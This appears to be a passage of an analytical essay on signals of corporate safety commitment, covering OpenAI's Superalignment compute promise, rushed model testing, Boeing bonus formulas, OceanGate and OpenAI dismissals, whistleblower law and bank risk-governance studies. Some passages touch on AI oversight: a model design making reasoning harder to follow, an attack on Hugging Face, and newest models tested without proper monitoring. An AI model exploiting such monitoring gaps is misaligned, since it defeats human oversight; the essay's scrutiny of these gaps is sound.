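In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. The promise specified an amount, a purpose and a deadline, which is more than most companies offer.

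The unit was less clear, because "secured to date" limits the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had obtained by July 2023 but is easy to misread as a fifth of everything the company would ever use. The difference is large at a growing company. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles its use every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. A fifth of the total would be 300 units, while a fifth of the first year's use would be 20 units, or 1.3% of the total.

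Even the team apparently didn't know what it had been promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members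 to other work. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have been disappointed with their employer, but Leike supported their central complaint under his own name. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of chips from the start. People outside the team decided each quarter how much of its publicly promised share it received. The sources said that Sutskever, who stopped working with the team after the dispute over Altman, was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for that share.

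Tech Brew reports that a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If OpenAI had spread the promised 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received about 4% by the time OpenAI disbanded it, ten months in. The team was well behind that schedule if the 1–2% refers to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, but could have been closer if it refers to the larger amount OpenAI had in 2024. The four years also do not end until July 2027.

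In July 2024 several senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the US Senate (2024), whether it would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. Their question left out the commitment's qualifier, "secured to date". OpenAI replied that it still upheld the commitment and had always intended it for safety work throughout the company. In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman also said it applied to "safety efforts across the entire company".

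OpenAI's original announcement partly supports this reply, because OpenAI said then that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to that effort. If OpenAI now counts ChatGPT's safety tests towards the 20%, it can meet the target partly by relabelling work it was already doing.

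Disbanding the team didn't necessarily mean cutting the work. OpenAI (2024) wrote that safety work had always happened across the company, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for moving the researchers into the main research group, while acknowledging that critics had good reason to be sceptical. But the change made safety's share harder to measure, because the work no longer had its own budget or staff list. Staff are still easier to count than computing power, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term safety had left.

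The 20% that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is a different figure because it covers monitoring current models, not research into controlling future ones.

### How much time testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for the new o3 model. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the account came from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. One current tester called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

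These articles all retell one newspaper report, so an outsider should count them as one piece of evidence. METR, which tested o3 from outside, gave that report some support under its own name. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* quotes METR as saying it had "relatively little time", and less than it had for OpenAI's earlier model o1. In 2024, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through its safety tests.

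OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that testers sometimes examined unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI said these were almost identical to the final ones.

The reply could be right, because calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that testers have a 5% chance of finding each day. They would have about a 30% chance of finding it within a week (1 − 0.95⁷), and would almost certainly find it within six months. If automation let them do four days' testing in one, their chance of finding it within a week would rise to about 76%, which is still worse than six months of the older method. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's automated tests make up for the lost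 time unless the company publishes how much the tests catch.

Automation also doesn't make up for tests that a company skips. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, specialists give a model extra training to see whether someone could adapt it for uses such as making biological weapons.

OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group still formally reviewed o3's test results and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold for any of the risks OpenAI tracks. Even if the group followed the procedure perfectly, it could miss a danger that the testers hadn't had time to find.

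Comparable figures for launches after April 2025 do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether testers now get more time. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model, which gave its staff at least six extra weeks for security and alignment work, but that doesn't show how long they will have to test the finished model. Companies could largely answer this question by publishing, for each launch, when testers received the final version and how many days they spent testing it.

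### Boeing's bonus formula after the door-plug blowout

Outsiders can also look for a company's priorities in its executive pay, because publicly traded companies have to explain how they calculate it. Boeing changed its formula after a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, and changed it again a year later.

| Bonus year | Weight on operations at Commercial Airplanes | Weight at the other two divisions | What counted as operations |
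|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25% | 25% | Operational goals, including safety and quality |
| 2024 | 60% | 25% | Safety and quality only |
| 2025 | 20% | 20% | Safety and "execution", under one score for the whole company |

Financial results made up the rest. NZ Herald criticised the 2024 change for coming only after an accident and for leaving the other divisions' bonuses mostly dependent on financial results.

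The 60% also covered more than safety. The Advisors' Blog's *How Boeing’s Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024) quotes the list of measures for Commercial Airplanes. Some were closely related to the accident, such as reducing "traveled work" (assembly tasks that workers finish out of sequence), which AJOT reported had contributed to the blowout. But the list also included delivering 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023, so executives could raise their safety and quality score by getting stored planes to customers.

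Boeing also added a safety condition to its long-term share awards. One part of the award depended on cash flow, and executives would lose a quarter of that part if they finished two safety projects a year late, or all of it if they took longer. One project was a survey of the company's safety culture, which they could complete whatever employees answered. A similar award from 2023 paid nothing because cash flow was too low, so a safety penalty could not have reduced it.

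Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) gives Commercial Airplanes a score of 0% under the bonus formula for 2024. The former chief executive, David Calhoun, received no annual bonus that year. If Boeing added up the weighted parts, both the financial part and the safety and quality part must have scored zero. Poor safety and quality therefore probably did reduce executives' bonuses in the formula's first year.

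Boeing then cut the weight on operations to 20%, explaining that a single score would unite the workforce behind the same goals. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) says the company planned to keep this structure for 2026.

### What safety is worth in a $1 million bonus

Suppose an executive would receive a bonus of $1 million for meeting every target exactly. Under Boeing's 2025 formula, safety and execution together have a weight of 20%. Their score can range from a floor of 0% to a cap of 200%, and 100% means on target. They therefore pay

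$1,000,000 × 0.20 × score.

Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) gives the results for 2025. Cash flow contributed 76 percentage points, earnings 0, revenue 40, and safety and execution 15, for a total of 131% of target. Safety and execution scored 75%, since meeting the target would have contributed 20 points.

| Safety and execution score | Paid for safety and execution | Whole bonus if finance is on target | Whole bonus with the 2025 financial results |
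|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (floor) | $0 | $800,000 | $1,160,000 |
| 75% (2025 result) | $150,000 | $950,000 | $1,310,000 |
| 100% (target) | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,360,000 |
| 200% (cap) | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,560,000 |

Even if safety and execution had scored zero in 2025, the executive would have received $160,000 more than the target bonus. The score also cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero, a worse safety record does not reduce the bonus any further under this part of the formula.

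These figures overstate how much pay depends on safety alone, because they combine safety with execution and Boeing sets no separate weights for the two. If each counts for half, the executive would lose $100,000 by missing every safety goal, compared with being on target. Kelly Ortberg, the current chief executive, whose target bonus was $3 million, would lose $300,000, about 1.4% of his $22 million total target pay.

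The two halves can also work against each other. Boeing listed delays in certifying new versions of the 737 among its execution problems for 2025. An executive can therefore be paid less when certification takes longer, even if the extra time makes the aircraft safer.

Boeing's directors have a stronger tool in the individual performance score, which takes safety into account and multiplies an executive's whole bonus by 0% to 120%. They could use it to cancel the bonus after a serious accident. In 2025 they gave every top executive 100%, so it changed nobody's pay. Boeing can also reclaim pay for some kinds of misconduct or negligence that compromise safety.

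Boeing could also argue that its financial targets reward safety, because it lists quality and safety among the things that drive cash flow, earnings and revenue. The production slowdown after the blowout was one reason the 2023 share award paid nothing, which supports this argument. But under financial targets, executives lose pay for unsafe decisions only when the consequences become expensive, which may happen years later or never. Studies that relate pay to product failures can test whether bonuses like these change what executives do.

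Outsiders may find no comparable formula for an AI or robotaxi company. Private companies generally don't have to publish how they pay their executives, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, reports pay for its own top executives. Unless a company discloses how it links pay to safety, outsiders should record that link as unknown.

### Product work and easy targets

A company can have a large safety staff who spend much of their time on its products. Suppose it reports 100 safety employees, but 60 of them train its chatbot to stop refusing harmless questions. That work is useful, but the product team would have needed it anyway. Job advertisements, published research and former employees can help an outsider estimate how the staff's time is split between safety and product work. An outsider can also ask which of these employees would have nothing to do if the company cancelled its next launch.

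Safety work isn't always easy to distinguish from product work. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work for future ones. Such tests can prevent harm, but they also help the company release its next product.

Bonus targets can be misleading if executives nearly always meet them. If an executive gets $200,000 for meeting a safety target and nothing for missing it, and meets it 95% of the time, the average loss is only $10,000 a year, so the bonus is almost part of their salary. An outsider can check this by collecting several years of scores and seeing whether safety ever scored badly in a year when the financial targets scored well.

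Boeing's 2025 results don't clearly pass this test. Safety and execution together scored 75% while finance scored 145%, but the shortfalls Boeing listed were delays in certifying aircraft and seats, which it classified as execution. All the safety results it listed were favourable, including an injury rate of 1.54 against a target of 1.6, so safety alone may have scored at or above target.

The measures also need checking. Boeing's directors told shareholders that the company had reduced rework, meaning repairs to faulty assembly, by 60% across its airplane programmes. But the investor update reports a 30% reduction in rework for the 737 and 787, and a 60% reduction in traveled work, meaning jobs finished later in the assembly sequence than planned.

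## Finding out what happens to employees who object

Employees see test results, drafts and arguments that outsiders never see. If one of them objects to a decision, the company's response is evidence of how much objections count there. Colleagues also learn from that response whether to raise the next problem.

Outsiders mostly hear about employee objections that ended badly, because it isn't news when a manager listens to a worried engineer and postpones a test.

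### Where to look

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public resignations | What a well-placed employee thought of the company's decisions | The writer chooses what to tell, and may be joining a competitor |
| Court filings | Contracts, dates, internal messages and both sides' accounts | Each side argues its own case, and a settlement can end disclosure |
| Regulators' findings | Sworn testimony, weighed by someone outside the company | They often arrive years later, after an accident |
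| Severance terms | Whether people who leave are free to criticise | The terms may forbid people to reveal them |
| Petitions and open letters | How many employees share a concern | Signing costs little unless the company punishes it |

Once an outsider has found a dismissal or resignation, four questions help in reading it:

- **Did the rule exist beforehand?** If a company dismisses someone for breaking a rule, it should be able to produce the text and its date.
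- **Did the company treat like cases alike?** The best comparison is with employees who did the same thing but had not objected to anything.
- **Did anyone answer the objection on its merits?** A test result or a technical reason is an answer. A reminder of the launch date isn't.
- **How do the departures compare with ordinary turnover?** People leave technology companies all the time.

Suppose 14 members of a 30-person safety team leave within a year, while the company's other teams lose 20% of their staff. At that 20% rate, the safety team would lose about six people. If people left independently, the chance of 14 or more departures would be about 1 in 1,100. But friends leave together and a rival may hire several people at once, so the true chance is higher. An unusually high rate suggests that something drove people out or drew them away, but an outsider has to learn what it was from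 the people who left.

### OceanGate's director of marine operations

OceanGate built the Titan submersible to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded, killing Stockton Rush, the chief executive, and the four other people aboard. The US Coast Guard published its investigation report in August 2025.

In January 2018, Rush asked David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, to inspect Titan before the engineers handed it over. Lochridge wrote a report listing several safety problems. He was especially worried about the carbon-fibre hull, which he wanted scanned for hidden flaws. He discussed the report with Rush and other managers at a meeting the next day, and OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards.

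OceanGate responded to the concern about the hull by saying that sensors would pick up the sound of the material starting to fail. Lochridge argued in a court filing that such a warning might come only milliseconds before an implosion. Whoever was right, a scan could have told them more about the hull's condition. Lochridge had broken no rule by writing the report, since the chief executive had asked for the inspection.

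Other senior staff had similar experiences. Tony Nissen, OceanGate's director of engineering, testified that the company fired him in 2019 after he refused to let Titan go to the Titanic. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. It listed the company's toxic workplace culture among the factors that contributed to the deaths.

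The hull Lochridge inspected developed a crack, and OceanGate replaced it before the dives to the Titanic began, so the implosion doesn't prove that he was right about every item in his report. But the Coast Guard found that the company also failed to investigate signs of damage to the second hull after its 2022 expedition. By then, the two managers best known for objecting had been gone for years.

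Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblower cases. OceanGate sued him, accusing him of sharing confidential information, and he countersued. They settled in late 2018, and he dropped his complaint. The Coast Guard criticised OSHA for not investigating promptly and thoroughly, and said that OSHA and the Coast Guard had coordinated poorly. It called this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early.

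### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that his team was short of computing power and that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so his criticism calls for some caution, though concern about safety might also lead someone to choose a different employer.

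The same week, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although he expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

These terms made silence hard for outsiders to interpret. Suppose ten people leave a company where 30% of leavers have serious safety concerns, and 40% of those would speak publicly if they were free to. The chance that nobody speaks is then about 28% (0.88¹⁰). If an exit agreement cuts the share who would speak from 40% to 5%, that chance rises to about 86%, so silence is likely even at a troubled company.

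Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Altman had signed them, though he may not have read them closely. Within days, OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also told former employees that it would not enforce existing bans unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

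OpenAI changed the terms only after journalists exposed them, so the change is weak evidence of its priorities. It still helped outsiders, because former employees could now speak, which also made their silence somewhat more informative.

The dispute then turned to what employees could tell the government. In July 2024, according to the Press Herald (2024), whistleblowers wrote that they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, about illegal restrictions in OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the company about the agreements. Whistleblower Network News reported that other senators also raised them in their letter about the 20% computing promise. In that letter, which the US Senate published, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and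 asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and later published its policy on raising concerns.

An open letter from June 2024 also suggests that some OpenAI employees did not feel free to speak openly. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that current and former staff asked AI companies to let researchers raise concerns, internally and publicly, without fear of retaliation. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names. Even if OpenAI had no intention of punishing anyone, their fear would have kept outsiders from learning about problems.

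### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also been involved in the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of the events before the firings. In September, a news article described a new model design that made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly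 found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

OpenAI made its case in short statements quoted in two 2026 CBS News articles, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* and *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied at length in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight and advisory groups.

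| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What did they do wrong? | They "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" | Nothing. They acted within their jobs and the working norms of the time |
| Did a clear rule exist? | They violated "clear policies" | OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation |
| Did they leak the model design? | It suspected that they had passed details to Greenblatt | They were not the article's source, and it undermined their own work |
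| Did managers know of the outside contacts? | Its public statement gave no details | Balesni checked with his managers, worked with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Why did Wang see an executive's email? | Its public statement gave no details | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

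*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) adds that when Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides could be right about whether the rule existed beforehand. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information while it was still working out what staff could tell METR during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the relevant rules and their dates, without revealing anything about a model.

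The Signal chats don't settle the question. If the researchers' messages disappeared, OpenAI had reason to worry about their contents but little evidence of what they were. Many people also use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

OpenAI had dismissed people over alleged leaks before, in spring 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. These cases suggest that OpenAI was consistently strict, at least with its safety researchers. All five people had worked on safety, but safety researchers also have more reason to talk to outsiders, and journalists are more likely to report their dismissals. An outsider would need to know what happened to product engineers who shared similar material.

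A separate episode is more informative about whether OpenAI answered safety objections on their merits. According to Constantin, 20 Democratic members of Congress cited The New York Times in a letter to Altman on 29 October about an earlier warning. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep launches on schedule.

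If that account is accurate, the executives answered a safety concern by citing the schedule. The day the lawmakers wrote, OpenAI reported that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the attack, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built that system knowing what had happened, so the result doesn't show that better monitoring in the spring would have worked equally well. But it suggests the two employees had identified a real gap.

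The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit outside assessors' access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, which is evidence against the first fear. Limits on access are harder to rule out because, according to the researchers, Altman had promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, while the November agreements gave each assessor a defined scope.

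### The resignations of David Robinson and Jacob Coxon

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) describes his 3 October essay in The Atlantic, in which he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes. In an interview with NPR, he called the company's culture broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

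OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026) adds that the company said it slows down when needed. It had done so only days earlier, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training.

Robinson is a valuable witness because his job let him see the evidence behind 12 launches. But his criticism is about the culture. To learn from him who had the authority to decide on launches, an outsider would have to ask which ones he would have delayed, whom he told, and what reason they gave for going ahead.

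Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged the company's current models low-risk. Hubinger thus shared much of Coxon's worry about the future, but his estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic was acting responsibly, the part of Coxon's criticism that concerned the company's decisions.

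Coxon's resignation also shows why outsiders should separate two kinds of objection. Some people leave because the company overruled them about a particular product, and only their departures are direct evidence of who makes the company's decisions. Others leave because they think nobody should be building such systems yet, and they might leave even a company where safety staff could block any launch.

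Two resignations in a few weeks are too few to show unusual turnover. Senior people who don't work on safety leave OpenAI too. The Next Web reports that the company lost its product chief, the head of its Sora video project and the chief technology officer of its enterprise business on one day in April 2026. The departures in 2024 were more striking, because nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety left within months. OpenAI disbanded two more safety-related teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, which makes it harder to compare turnover among safety staff with turnover among other employees over time.

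### When a company is right to dismiss someone

A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, including people who work on safety. Details of an advanced model's design could help a competitor or a hostile government build something dangerous. OpenAI had particular reason to worry in autumn 2026, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Companies may also be less willing to share secrets with outside assessors if employees pass on further information in private chats.

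A dismissal for a proven leak is weak evidence of how much a company values safety, because a company would fire someone for leaking whether or not it cared about safety. An accusation of leaking alone is even weaker evidence. OceanGate made a similar accusation against Lochridge.

A company can enforce a genuine rule selectively, against people it already finds troublesome. Even when it has a strong case against someone, it can frighten other employees by refusing to explain where the limit is. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct was normal one month and grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI was left guessing what was allowed. They asked the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without conceding anything about their own cases.

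Someone independent of both sides could examine the evidence in private. The Safety and Security Committee is a natural candidate, because the researchers wrote to it and it can demand information from the company. Without such a review, outsiders depend on what OpenAI chooses to release. Nolan (2026) argues more generally in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about safety incidents.

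The researchers' letter also suggests a way to test their claim that the dismissals silenced colleagues. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If far fewer sign the next petition on a similar subject, that would support the claim, although the number could also fall because the company had done some of what employees wanted.

### What the law protects

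Since 2000, a US law known as AIR21 has protected airline employees who report safety violations. Congress extended the protection to employees of aircraft makers in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. California's SB 53 has protected some employees of AI developers since January 2026.

| | AIR21 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
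| What they can report | Suspected violations of federal aviation safety rules | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Whom they can tell | Their employer or the federal government | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| How they enforce it | A complaint to OSHA within 90 days, which can lead to reinstatement and back pay | A lawsuit, which can lead to a court order and payment of legal fees |

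Under both laws, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. How the company treated other employees who broke the same rule can therefore matter a great deal in court.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let these employees report dangers anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must generally inform its officers and directors every quarter. Such a channel helps only if employees trust it, and many Boeing employees did not trust theirs.

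Neither law gives employees a general right to tell the public. METR and Redwood Research are not on SB 53's list, so the law would probably not protect a conversation with them, even one about a catastrophic risk. It also would not cover many ordinary concerns, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks testers need another two weeks may have no protection under SB 53 unless the lack of time creates a danger on that scale or violates the company's published framework.

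Legal protection can also come too late. Lochridge had filed his complaint under a similar law for seamen, and OSHA still had not finished investigating when he gave up the case later that year.

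## Which signals predict safety outcomes, and how to weigh them together

Cases such as Cruise, Boeing and OpenAI show what happened at particular companies, but not how often a visible signal goes with good results. To find that out, researchers compare many companies and check whether those with the signal did better. The main studies cover banks, makers of food and medical products, large American companies in general, and workplaces where employees can get hurt. None sampled AI or robotaxi companies, so an outsider has to judge how much of each result applies to those companies.

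### Risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer has much the same job as a head of safety, because both have to restrain colleagues who are rewarded for going ahead. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the standing of these officers at 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. Working mostly from public filings for 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts into an index:

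- whether the bank had a chief risk officer for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

On the worst 5% of trading days, a typical bank's shares lost an average of 4.7%. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical difference between banks) had losses on such days that were 5.4% to 13.2% smaller the following year, depending on the statistical method. Its shares would have lost about 4.1% to 4.4% on a bad day instead of 4.7%, a real but modest difference.

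A cautious bank may both appoint a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, without the appointment causing the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk controls more than other banks afterwards, which is consistent with each bank having a fairly fixed culture. Further tests suggested that culture wasn't the whole explanation, but Ellul and Yerramilli conceded that its effects are very hard to separate from those of risk controls.

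Whether a powerful risk officer makes a bank cautious or is only a symptom of caution matters more to a regulator than to an outsider. If the officer is only a symptom, forcing reckless banks to appoint one will achieve little, but an outsider can still use the symptom to recognise a cautious bank. Having a chief risk officer stops being a useful signal once every bank has one. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, and all of them did by 2008. But in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them, so rank and pay still distinguished one bank from another.

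Banks with riskier businesses also tended to score higher on the index. As a result, the link between the index and losses was statistically significant only after Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for differences in size and business. Similarly, the AI company with the largest safety department may also have the most dangerous models, so an outsider should compare it with companies doing similar work.

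Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied 372 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, but they knew whom the risk officer reported to at only 85. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for other differences, they found that returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher than at other banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

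These differences are very large, but they come from only 13 banks, seven where the risk officer reported to the board and six where the officer reported to the chief executive. The comparison group also includes banks with no risk officer on the executive board. If access to the top protects a bank, banks whose risk officer reports to the chief executive should do at least as well as those. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives put growth ahead of risk, but with six banks, one or two unusually bad loan books could also explain the result. The finding is a reason to ask whether a safety officer can reach the board directly, but a weak reason to rate a company lower for following the FAA's advice to airlines and having the officer report to the chief executive.

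The results on bank risk committees are a reason for caution about formal structures. Having a committee was associated with returns 31 to 49 points lower in the clearest results, while each meeting it held during the year was associated with returns about 5 to 7 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did as well as a bank without one, and the average was about four.

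Evidence on the directors themselves is mixed. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did no better in the crisis and sometimes did worse. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau and Thum, 2024) reports that German banks with more competent supervisory boards had lower losses. A career in finance may be a poor measure of competence, or the two countries' boards may work differently. *Risk governance*, a later study of US banks, found that both performance and the risk of large losses were related to whether boards used risk appetite practices, which set how much risk the bank will accept. Together, the bank studies suggest that outsiders should pay more attention to what a board does than to who sits on it.

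### Internal reports, option pay and safety climate

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. They found that companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an earlier version of the research found that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) interprets a high volume of reports as a sign that managers are trying to address problems early.

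NAVEX sells reporting systems and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result. Only 8.1% of the reports concerned workplace safety, and more than half were about personnel matters such as harassment. Lawsuits are also an indirect measure of accidents. According to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment*, companies that were growing fast or had weak governance used their systems less, so few reports may be a symptom of poor management rather than the cause of the lawsuits.

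Encouraging employees to report misconduct without acting on their reports could make matters worse. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which the punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it often is in real companies. The paper warns that a reporting system can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. An outsider who learns how many reports a company received should therefore also ask how many led to a change.

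Executive pay has a more direct link to unsafe products. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed now, so the executive gains if the shares rise and loses nothing if they fall. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) argued that this makes chief executives less careful. *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015) reports that the three researchers studied 386 chief executives at makers of consumer staples and health products between 2004 and 2011. Where options made up more of the chief executive's pay, the company was more likely to have a recall and had more of them. NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* adds that the link was weaker for founders and, generally, for long-serving chief executives.

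Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because a careful company that finds a fault will recall the product, while a careless one may say nothing. Bold companies may also choose to pay in options, in which case the options result from the boldness. The founder result is relevant to AI because co-founders run both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The largest body of research concerns safety climate, employees' shared view of how important safety is. *Workplace Safety* (Christian and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many studies and found that a work group's safety climate was more closely associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor it compared. But *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards, and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better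 than climate predicted future injuries. Workers who have seen a colleague hurt apparently conclude that managers don't care much about safety.

An employee survey taken after an accident, like those the FAA's panel read at Boeing, partly reflects the accident. Surveys taken before an accident are better evidence, particularly their questions about managers. Beus and colleagues found that, of the parts of safety climate they examined, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

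### How much a statistical link is worth

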